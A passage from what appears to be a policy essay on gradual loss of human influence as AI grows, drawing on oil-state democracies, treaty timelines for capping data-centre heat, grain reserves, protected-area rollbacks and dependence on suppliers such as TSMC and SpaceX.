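*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Oil states offer some evidence of how governments behave when they need less from their citizens. Many are authoritarian, which fits the argument. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It has remained one, and it saves much of the money in a public fund. It still needs its citizens' work, so it is not a full test, but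 it suggests that institutions are more likely to last if people build them before the wealth arrives. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI follow its developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the slow loss of influence, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### Warning signs

Total heat needs monitoring long before it is dangerous, because agreements take time. Countries began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973, and it came into force 21 years later. If a heat treaty took equally long, talks to cap data centres at 51 TW would have to start when the centres used about 2.7 TW, roughly 50 times as much as now, assuming they grew by 15 per cent a year. At the 50 per cent growth of AI-focused centres, talks would have had to start at about 10 GW, and those centres already averaged 18 GW in 2025.

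Shrinking reserves are a sign that the margin for error is shrinking too. These reserves include stored food, land set aside for wildlife and the unused room below the heat ceiling. The world's grain stocks would last less than four months at the normal rate of use, so even a brief loss of sunlight could cause famine. If companies or governments drew down reserves to meet AI's demand, the agreed shares might still appear to be met until the first bad year.

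Exceptions tend to accumulate. Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues counted 3,749 occasions between 1892 and 2018 when governments shrank, abolished or weakened protected areas. These changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain, and loosened the rules on three times as much. The FCC's approval of a million orbital data centres without an environmental review could likewise become a precedent for more exceptions. A public register of every waiver, with an expiry date for each, would at least show how many there are.

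Dependence on one supplier can help enforcement at first. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and SpaceX launches most of the mass that reaches orbit, so a government that controls either has considerable power over AI's growth. But a supplier that people can't replace can also dictate terms to them by threatening to stop, without breaking any agreement. A useful test for each supplier of food, power or light is whether people could get through a year without it.
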